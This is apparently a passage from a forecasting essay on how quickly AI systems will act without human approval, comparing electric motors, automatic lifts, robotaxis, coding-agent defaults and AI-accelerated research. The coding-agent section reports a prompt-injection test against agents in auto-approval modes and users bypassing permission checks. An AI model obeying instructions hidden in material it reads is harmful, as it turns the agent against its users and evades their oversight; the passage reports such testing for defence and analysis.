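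Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the factories that electricity had to change. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The whole system ran all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For years, though, owners mostly put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills one large motor drove over a thousand looms. Owners who made this change were often disappointed by the savings, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

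The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so firms could build lighter, single-storey plants and arrange the machines in the order of the work. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give several reasons for the delay. The old plants still worked, and replacing them was not profitable. Electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. Many firms then waited for the good investment climate of the 1920s to build new plants.

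*Gains from factory electrification* (2025) supports part of this account with North Carolina records from 1905 to 1926. It finds that manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who did not, and it links the delays to power transmission and finance.

The table shows how fast electric motors spread through American factories. It divides the motors' horsepower capacity, from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, by Devine's totals for all the power that drove factory machinery.

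| Year | Electric share | Yearly growth rate of the odds over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 0.30 |
| 1909 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 1919 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 1929 | 78% | 0.12 |

A forecaster in 1899 who extended the growth of the previous decade would have expected electric motors to supply half the power by 1909. They supplied a quarter that year and reached half in about 1918, some 35 years after their first use. Their share grew at an average logistic rate of 0.14 per year from 1899 to 1929. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes about 31 years.

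The effect on productivity came later still. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute the surge partly to a sharp fall in immigration and a 50 to 70% rise in real industrial wages over a decade.

People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite this history, but it is better evidence of how fast productivity rises than of how fast firms stop requiring human approval. A shop can let an agent pay refunds by changing a permission, much as a mill owner could replace the engine and keep the shafts. The shop may gain little until it reorganises its work around the agent, but the agent is already paying refunds without human approval.

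### Automatic lifts

Lifts look like a closer match, because building owners removed the operators from machines that could run without them. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, tells the usual story. The driverless lift arrived in 1900, but passengers stepped in, saw no operator and walked out. In 1945 New York's operators went on strike and kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry won passengers over with advertisements, a recorded voice and a red stop button. On this account, public fear held the technology back for about 50 years.

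Miller (2026) found in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap* that the story is not quite true. By his account, the first lift that could run itself came 25 years before the first office tower that used one, and the strike did not close the gap.

The lifts of 1900 could not run without an operator in a busy building. Push-button lifts of the 1890s suited private houses and small blocks of flats, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In the second part of that history, Gray writes that they answered one call at a time, passengers had to work the doors, and only a slow car could be relied on to stop level with the floor. In 1925 engineers at Otis, the lift manufacturer, applied for patents on a system that could collect several passengers on one trip with no operator. Another version kept an operator in the loop to press the floor buttons, close the doors and start the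 car.

Building owners then removed operators where the job was easiest. Otis sold the operatorless version mainly for apartment houses, where two lifts running day and night needed four operators at a cost of about $4,000 a year. Some busier buildings used operators during rush hours and ran the lifts without them at quiet times.

The Otis engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. He presumably means the first in a large commercial building. Nervousness played a part, and Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* says manufacturers added recorded messages in the 1950s to help passengers who struggled without an operator.

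The number of elevator operators then fell fairly quickly. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, from Real Time 1960s, gives a union president's figures of 35,000 operators in New York in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of 71%. A forecaster could draw different lessons by counting from 1900, when the machine could do a small part of the job, or from 1950, when it could do nearly all of it.

Lifts are also an unusual case. Quartz's *Automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports the economist James Bessen's finding that lift operator was the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had eliminated. People remember the lift operator because the job vanished, so the example is a poor guide to how often automation eliminates an occupation.

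### Driverless cars

In 2009 Google began the driverless-car project that later became Waymo. Its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start a paid service until 2025, and EVMagz reported in 2026 that the company still lacked permits for fully autonomous operation in California.

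Whether Brin was wrong depends on whether limited rides with a safety driver count. By 2017 Waymo was giving rides to selected residents of Phoenix, but with a safety driver at the wheel, so a human was still on the loop. Waymo first offered rides without a safety driver to the general public there in October 2020.

The safety drivers stayed for years partly because the rate of rare accidents takes so long to measure. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the rule of three, a company's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death for it to be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher than that. Waymo's cars had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News' *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Companies can use minor crashes to judge safety much sooner, but only by assuming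 that these predict fatal ones.

Waymo's service grew rapidly once its cars no longer had human drivers. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to Sherwood News and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Waymo started 2025 in three cities, and its driverless service had reached 14 by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

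Growth in California has been less steady. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But rides for the whole quarter were 3% below the previous quarter's, and weekly rides in September were only about 8% above April's peak. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, which may explain much of the dip.

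Miles and rides can show different trends. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California that quarter but gave slightly fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause had left cars in the wrong places. An empty car still drives without approval, so its miles belong in a count of unapproved driving, but including them in an estimate of journeys would make the estimate too high.

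Waymo's share of travel is tiny. Waymo (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, about 0.1% of Uber's 13.5 billion trips and deliveries worldwide that year. Its share of all driving is even smaller. Californians drive very roughly 80 billion miles a quarter, and Waymo's cars carried riders for about 17 million, or roughly one mile in 5,000.

The time from there to a majority depends on which growth rate continues. If the odds grew by 50% a year, as California's rides did, half of all miles would be driverless in about 21 years. If they grew as fast as Waymo's national rides did between May 2024 and March 2026, it would take about seven years. Both rates come from one company's records, and neither calculation allows for the time needed to build the cars.

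Waymo's own target can be tested sooner. In February 2026, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana outlined a path to a million weekly trips that year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Rides had been doubling about every 11 months, and at that rate Waymo would reach a million a week in early 2027. California supplied about 357,000 a week in September, so the other states would have to supply nearly 650,000 for Waymo to meet its target.

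### Coding agents

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which an automated check replaces most of Claude Code's requests for approval. The mode was first a preview for one type of plan, and the company recommended using it only in isolated environments. All users could turn it on from 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October Anthropic began extending that default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

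The change was fast because users already had the software, the new mode needed no new equipment, and the company could switch the default for everyone on a plan at once. Many users had also stopped wanting permission prompts. By June, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

Large organisations adopted the new mode more slowly. In August it was still optional on the Enterprise plan and for customers who used Claude through cloud companies, so that their administrators had time to review it. Some didn't wait, including the health company Garner Health, which made it the default for all 550 employees.

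The new default also leaves some important approvals in place. At Adobe and at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, the agent works alone and then gives engineers a finished code change to review. A person may therefore still decide whether new code goes into a live product, which may be the decision with the largest consequences. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. The case is strong evidence that approval of intermediate steps can end within months, but much weaker evidence that approval of the final step can end as quickly.

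Other vendors had let users turn off approval earlier. By 2025 the code editor Cursor and Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, had an optional setting nicknamed "YOLO mode" that ran commands without asking. By July 2026 OpenAI's Codex had modes called Auto-review and Full Access. Unlike an option, a default also applies to people who never open the settings. A forecaster should therefore record the date of each vendor's default separately and not assume that the whole industry moved in August.

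A vendor can restore human approval as the default just as fast as it removed it. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Three Claude models in the new mode each faced 720 attacks, and none succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded in Auto-review mode and 19.03% in Full Access. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which has updated Auto-review since the test. One widely reported theft of customers' data could lead a vendor to restore approval overnight, whereas a factory owner who had switched to electricity could not easily have gone back to steam.

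### General use of generative AI

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used surveys to estimate how many people use generative AI, software that produces text, images or code. They found that about 40% of working-age Americans used it within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the personal computer about 20% after three. By May 2026, generative AI had reached 62%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* If the 40% and 62% figures are comparable, the odds of use grew at a rate of about 0.5 a year. At that rate, adoption would take nearly nine years to rise from 10% to 90%.

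Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT's spread with that of older technologies. Electricity took about four decades to go from no American households to 70% of them, and the telephone took about six. Newer technologies spread faster, with the fitted time to 70% falling from about 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. On that trend, ChatGPT would have taken about ten and a half years to reach 30% of Americans, but it took about two and a half. The trend is fitted only to technologies that reached 70%, so it leaves out those that stalled. AI may also have had an easier start because people could open it in a browser on a device they already owned.

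Forecasts of AI use by firms differ. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to 2025 data on business spending, which rose from about 40% of American businesses paying for AI to about 80% by 2028. It warned that the sample probably leaned towards early adopters. Executives in seven countries, surveyed between May and July 2026, expected a much smaller rise. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

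All of these figures are weak evidence about AI acting without approval, because a person is present for most of this use. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a complaint reads the answer and decides whether to send it. The chatbot is useful even if one answer in ten is poor, because a bad answer wastes only a few seconds, but the retailer in the earlier example cannot drop approval until errors fall below one in a hundred. Using a chatbot also requires no change in the law, no insurance and no access to the company's bank account.

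Only about a quarter of users open these tools every day, so if 620 of every 1,000 adults use generative AI, about 155 use it daily. These figures don't measure how many people let it act alone. But because many people already use these tools, a vendor that changes a default reaches everyone who has its software, as happened with Claude Code.

### Rules for choosing a comparison

A forecaster should pick the comparison that matches autonomous AI systems on the features that determine how fast a technology spreads, even if another comparison is more famous. Five features explain most of the differences in speed between these cases.

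| Case | New hardware | Mistakes are easy to undo | Feedback on mistakes | Official permission | Need to reorganise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory motors | Yes | No, a new plant lasts decades | Slow | Partly, for power companies | Large |
| Automatic lifts | Yes | Not if someone is hurt | Fast for ordinary trips | Partly | Small |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Not after a crash | Slow for fatal crashes | Yes | Moderate |
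| Coding agents | No | Usually, before release | Often seconds | Rarely | Small at first |

If the work needs new machines, the forecaster should ask how long the old ones last and how quickly manufacturers can make replacements. The factories and the cars are good comparisons for a warehouse that must buy robots, but not for an insurer that already settles claims on a computer.

Firms can experiment sooner where they can undo mistakes. A shop that issues a wrong refund can usually ask for the money back, so the mistake is more like a bad code change than a car crash.

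The relevant speed of feedback is the time it takes to discover the most serious kind of mistake. Waymo learned within minutes whether a car had completed a trip, but needed years to learn much about deaths in crashes. A lender may likewise wait years to find out whether it approved the wrong borrowers.

When a regulator must approve each new place or use, adoption tends to come in steps. In August 2026, California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to an area covering 18 counties; it had previously received reports on five. A smooth curve fitted before such a decision can badly overestimate or underestimate later adoption.

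A forecaster should separate the organisational changes required for AI systems to act without human approval from those that would make such action more profitable. Only the required changes delay the point at which most decisions are made without approval. The others mostly delay the effect on the economy, as they did with electric motors.

Few kinds of work match one case on all five features. Like coding, prescription renewals need no new hardware, but like driving, they need official permission and can cause permanent harm. The forecaster can then use two comparisons, but should not average their growth rates. Suppose unapproved decisions have reached 10% in some field, and growth rates of 1 and 0.2 per year seem equally likely. Their average, 0.6, predicts a majority in less than four years. Used separately, the two rates predict a majority in about two years or about 11, with equal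 probability. Share trading took roughly a decade to go from a small minority to a majority, which is close to the slower forecast.

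## How to weigh the case for years against the case for decades

Forecasts for AI vary as widely as the historical comparisons. Some writers expect that within about two years AI will be able to do any office job, while others expect the economy to take decades to adapt. Both groups could be right, because AI may be able to do a job long before anyone lets it do that job alone.

### The case for decades

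*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but slowly. They distinguish between new methods (such as a better language model), the products companies build with them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly without speeding up adoption, because adoption faces different obstacles.

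Those obstacles are greatest in safety-critical work, where a mistake can injure someone. One of the essay's examples is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly, even if the underlying methods improve quickly.

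In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They don't expect progress to stall, but they say some of the necessary changes need many people to agree, which can take a very long time. For example, air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

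In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) went further and said that today's models could transform the economy without getting any better. The remaining work is to make agents reliable, connect them to existing systems, give them the unwritten knowledge of professions such as law and medicine, and change the laws that forbid their use. Narayanan thinks this could take a couple of decades and that the reorganisation of work has hardly begun.

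The economist Robin Hanson argues from history alone in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where "GPT" means general-purpose technology. He writes that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganise their work and invest in other things to go with them. He quotes Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to be quicker because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that a firm needs much more than access and ease of use to make money from it.

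Hanson says he doesn't follow AI's technical details closely and doesn't need to. This protects his forecast from hype, which he says he believed when he became an AI researcher in 1984. But it also means he could miss a real difference between AI and earlier technologies, such as that AI might help a factory owner redesign the factory, which an electric motor could not do.

### The case for years

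The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

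AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot this year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in August. The forecasts changed again in November, mostly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

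Lifland and colleagues checked the new forecast in several ways. If AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing experiments, keeps improving in a straight line, a superhuman researcher arrives in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating from staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's computer model, limited to runs that match METR's finding, gives February 2027.

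These dates are close together, but several of the methods depend on data about one company, so an error in that data would affect all of those methods. The computer model had also given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and are not yet sure why.

A superhuman researcher inside an AI company wouldn't by itself change how an insurer settles claims. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that AI could reach such firms as a "drop-in remote worker", able to do everything a remote employee does. A firm that hires someone to work from home provides a computer, some accounts and a few weeks of training, but doesn't reorganize around the new employee. The AI could use the same accounts and join the same meetings. On this view, earlier AI products needed a lot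 of integration because they could do only part of a job.

Narayanan answers that electric motors also began as drop-in replacements, with disappointing results. That is a fair warning about productivity, but managers could still stop requiring human approval for an AI remote worker's actions early on, since few managers approve every email an experienced employee sends.

Firms do supervise new employees. A claims handler might need a colleague's approval for every payment in the first month, and for payments above £5,000 for the rest of the first year. If firms treated a remote AI worker the same way, people would stop approving most of its payments within months. Firms might be more cautious with the AI, because they can't discipline it as they would a careless employee, and because its mistakes could appear in every office on the same day.

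### Fast software and slow organisations

An AI company can give every customer a new feature at once, as Anthropic did when it changed the default in its coding agent. The customers then have to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, rewrite contracts and retrain staff. Delivering the software quickly doesn't speed up this work, and this is the main reason to doubt that AI will spread as quickly as an app.

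Agents can spread without old organisations changing if new ones replace them. A new insurer could let agents settle claims from its first day, with no old computer system to connect and no claims department to reorganise. Suppose that such insurers have 1% of the market and that the ratio of their share to everyone else's grows by 40% a year. They would reach half the market in about 14 years, even if no older insurer changed.

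Counting from December 2026, that is around the end of 2040, which falls between "years" and "decades". The new insurers would still need licences, capital and customers who trust them. But older insurers would probably copy them before losing half the market, which would bring the date forward.

### AI that does its own installation

Engineers had to install earlier technologies, and managers had to redesign the work around them. AI may be able to do much of both. An agent can already write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and a more capable one could study how the firm handles claims and propose a better process.

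An AI agent that can connect itself to a company's systems still needs other people's permission to do so. Suppose an insurer takes 12 months to introduce an agent: six to connect it to the claims records, three for lawyers to check the plan, and three for a trial on real claims. If the agent does the first part in a week, the whole project still takes just over six months. A more capable agent won't shorten the trial if customers take up to three months to complain about a wrong decision.

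Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. An experienced claims handler may know which local garages inflate their repair estimates, though nobody has put it in a manual. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) proposes paying people to record themselves doing the work and training the next model on the recordings. This could work well for tasks on a screen. Staff have a reason to refuse if they expect the model to replace them, but a company needs recordings from only some of the people who do a job.

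Self-installation therefore removes technical delays but not those caused by the law, trust or waiting for results. A forecaster can ask firms how long each kind of delay lasted when they last introduced a new system. The time needed to get consent is the hardest to predict, since a board may argue about an agent for two years or approve it in an afternoon after a competitor cuts its prices.

### Weak links

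Economists have a more formal reason to expect slow growth even from very capable AI. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), Charles Jones showed how a shortage in one part of an economy can hold back the rest, however productive the rest is. For example, a factory with excellent machines produces little if its electricity keeps failing.

Narayanan describes software development in similar terms. Writing and fixing code was perhaps a third of the work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. If AI instantly did 90% of the work, the job would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast.

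The gains in this example stay modest for a long time and then rise steeply near the end. A small effect on the economy today therefore fits both forecasts. Narayanan and Hanson expect it, but it would also appear shortly before AI learned to do the last few steps.

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is about quality instead of speed. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so each step becomes more valuable as the others improve. Suppose a job has nine steps that go right 90% of the time and a tenth that goes right 80% of the time. Raising the tenth to 90% increases the share of jobs that succeed by about 4 percentage points. If AI first raises the other nine to 99%, the same improvement adds about 9 points.

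A firm would then pay more than twice as much to fix the last step. It might spend the money on a better-trained person, which supports the case for decades, or on automating the step, which supports the case for years. Narayanan expects the remaining human work to be mostly judgement and evaluation, where nobody can easily check whether AI is right. theahura sees no reason AI could not learn any particular human task, including managing other AIs. Neither economic model can settle this, because which steps AI can do is an input to both.

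These models also concern economic output, and they can support the opposite conclusion about human approval. If an insurance claim takes ten days to settle, nobody minds that approval takes one hour of it. If AI cuts everything else to a minute, approval accounts for 98% of the time. Approval then delays the economic gains, and it is the step the insurer most wants to remove.

### AI that speeds up AI research

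*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which included interviews with about 15 employees. The public part of the assessment relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's best estimate is that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

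The doubling is less certain than headlines suggested. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, although they give it free use of their models.

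Anthropic's own statements support the same conclusion. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches about twice its fastest earlier pace and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold, citing its expectations for future models and the overall rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models the company had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

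Doubling progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, or two in total. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. They have to improve three times as fast. Because the inputs are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
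2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so they need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits the calculation. But the calculation also shows how much a slow step can limit progress, even in a company trying hard to automate itself. Researchers who work ten times as fast produce only about twice the progress, because computing power doesn't grow faster to match.

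If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it, progress could accelerate much further. A simple extrapolation by Cotra leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

In July, Narayanan had already said that AI companies might well automate the improvement of their own systems, at least for qualities that a computer can measure, such as speed and efficiency. He doubted that this would soon make AI as creative as people, because nobody knows how to test creativity well enough to train for it. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show that he is wrong about creativity. But it makes his two-decade estimate less certain, because he allowed that a sudden change such as self-improvement could make the future unlike the past.

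### Why faster capability need not mean faster permission

Faster progress can keep a firm from collecting the evidence it needs to stop requiring human approval. Suppose an insurer needs to see 30,000 correct decisions before it trusts an agent, and it records 5,000 a month, so it needs six months. If a better model arrives every four months and the insurer adopts each one, it records only 20,000 decisions per model and never has enough evidence to trust any of them.

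The insurer could keep an older model or test each new one on past claims, but past claims can't show how people will behave once they know software is deciding. Fraudsters, for example, may change what they submit.

Some evidence takes years to collect, however good the model is. Narayanan points out that trials of a new medical treatment often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. A superhuman AI researcher might propose a cancer drug quickly, but people would still have to test it on patients to learn whether it worked.

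Firms also can't use models that AI companies keep to themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once this year and otherwise kept the same pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, when AI builds better AI.) The chart shows acceleration when it includes unreleased models, but an insurer deciding today whether to drop human approval can use only the public ones.

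Capability still affects permission, because the break-even rule justifies dropping human approval for larger decisions as mistakes become rarer. Better AI can also shorten a trial by finding doubtful cases for people to inspect.

### Deliberate restraint

The shortest forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development on purpose, so a forecaster has to estimate how likely a deliberate slowdown is. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, said in May that a slower pace would probably be good if someone could arrange it, but that no coordinated global slowdown existed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

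Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September, during METR's assessment. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that the law require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Under the plan, AI companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland and colleagues would welcome a general pause, but Amodei opposes one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

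As a rough calculation, suppose that an AI able to do most office work is four generations away and that each generation takes six months. Without any waiting, it would arrive in two years. A 60-day wait after each generation would add eight months, and a 90-day wait would add a year. The delay would give safety researchers valuable time, but it would not turn a forecast of years into one of decades. An open-ended international ban could, but it would have to last a long time and cover every country able to train such models.

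These proposals restrict the building of new AI, but the spread of decisions made without human approval depends on how people use the AI they already have. None of the proposals would require a person to approve an insurance payment, for example. If today's models are good enough for many tasks, as Narayanan believes, organisations could keep handing over decisions throughout a pause. A company that couldn't train a stronger model might even put more effort into selling the one it had.

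Public resistance has had clearer results, but mostly against data centres. On 3 November, voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited by Political Wire. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Such votes may make computing power scarcer and more expensive, but they don't stop a shop from using an agent to pay refunds. Resistance would affect human approval more directly if voters demanded that a person decide certain matters, such as benefits or bail.

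Narayanan hopes for that kind of restraint. He thinks AI owning and running companies would be a catastrophe for democracy even if the AI behaved well, and that people will need laws to prevent it. He and Kapoor describe their position as "as much a prescription as a prediction", so part of their forecast depends on people following their advice. A forecaster who doubts that people will follow it should expect a faster transition than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

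### What each side means by a transition

The two sides give dates for different events.

| Who | What the date is for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would prefer AI researchers to the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Narayanan | Organisations, professions and laws have adapted to AI | Around two decades |
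| Hanson | AI noticeably changes economic growth or the share of people in work | Decades |

The first two rows concern what AI can do, and the last two concern changes across the economy. All four forecasts could come true, since a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and economic growth could still look ordinary in 2040. None of them covers when most consequential decisions in any field will go ahead without human approval, which could happen well before the economy changes.

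Employment is also a poor guide to how far these systems have spread. Narayanan points out that employment among translators has stayed fairly stable, though machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago. Suppose 100 translators used to produce all of a country's 10,000 translated pages a week. If cheap software raises the total to a million pages and the translators still handle 10,000, all 100 can keep their jobs while 99% of the pages go out without a translator's approval.

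*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study published by METR, shows how to separate such questions. It asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. It asked separately whether such an acceleration would have extreme effects on society, such as a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year.

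A forecaster can do the same for human approval. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI can do all office work by 2028. If it can, there is a 60% chance that most insurance claims will be settled without human approval by the end of 2036. If it can't, the chance is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 45%. Even if the forecaster were certain that AI would be capable by 2028, the chance would rise only to 60%, because insurers might still require human approval.

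Even with clear definitions, the two sides disagree about whether AI will soon become good at work that is hard to check, how much of its own deployment it can manage, and whether firms and governments will let it. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-improvement matters much less to them than to their critics, because they think the limits are mostly outside the AI system. So theahura's claim that the debate is entirely about capability would not persuade them.

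A past forecast gives some support to treating the two subjects separately. In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, which predicted the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about society mostly went in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This is only one example, chosen by people on the other side of the argument, but it suggests that someone can be very good at predicting AI's abilities and much worse at predicting what people will do with them.

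### Which findings of 2026 favour each side

METR's assessment is the year's best evidence for forecasts that AI capability will advance quickly. Utah's prescription pilots and the new default in Claude Code are more direct evidence that the role of human approval can change quickly, although conditions in both cases were unusually favourable to it.

The evidence for decades includes a study of reliability by Narayanan's team at Princeton. The team used 10 to 12 measures to assess models that three leading companies released over about two years. The measures covered whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time, copes with small changes, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can repair. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can do only two of three things: handle many kinds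 of task, work where the stakes are high, and run without people.

This seems to conflict with METR's expectation that the length of tasks agents can do very reliably will grow about as fast as its published time horizons. But the two concern different measures, and an agent may handle much longer tasks than last year while still failing unpredictably on a fixed set of tasks. The value of a ten-point gain in success rate also depends on where an agent starts. Going from 60% to 70% removes a quarter of the failures, while going from 89% to 99% removes more than nine in ten. A firm should therefore look at the failures that remain on its own tasks.

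Evidence about organisations also leans towards a slower transition. The executives surveyed between May and July expected few firms to start using AI within three years, and some firms that already use agents seemed to grow more cautious about unreviewed changes in August. Lee Vinsel writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from his newsletter How to Think About Technology, that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". But most of this evidence concerns models released before METR's assessment, and executives' expectations are weak evidence about tools they haven't seen.

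The next year will test both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* group that 2027 would look much like 2025. If no superhuman researcher has arrived by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed. If one has arrived but insurers and hospitals still approve decisions much as they did in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right so far about what matters most for human approval.

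## How to build a forecast for one kind of work

A forecaster who wants a date for one kind of work has to estimate when ordinary organisations could stop approving each decision, and then how long most of them would take to stop. *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* cover AI's effects much more broadly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, recommends modelling the barriers to adoption separately for each sector.

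### The procedure

1. Choose one kind of decision, a country and an end point that someone could measure, such as "more than half of these decisions take effect without a person approving each one".
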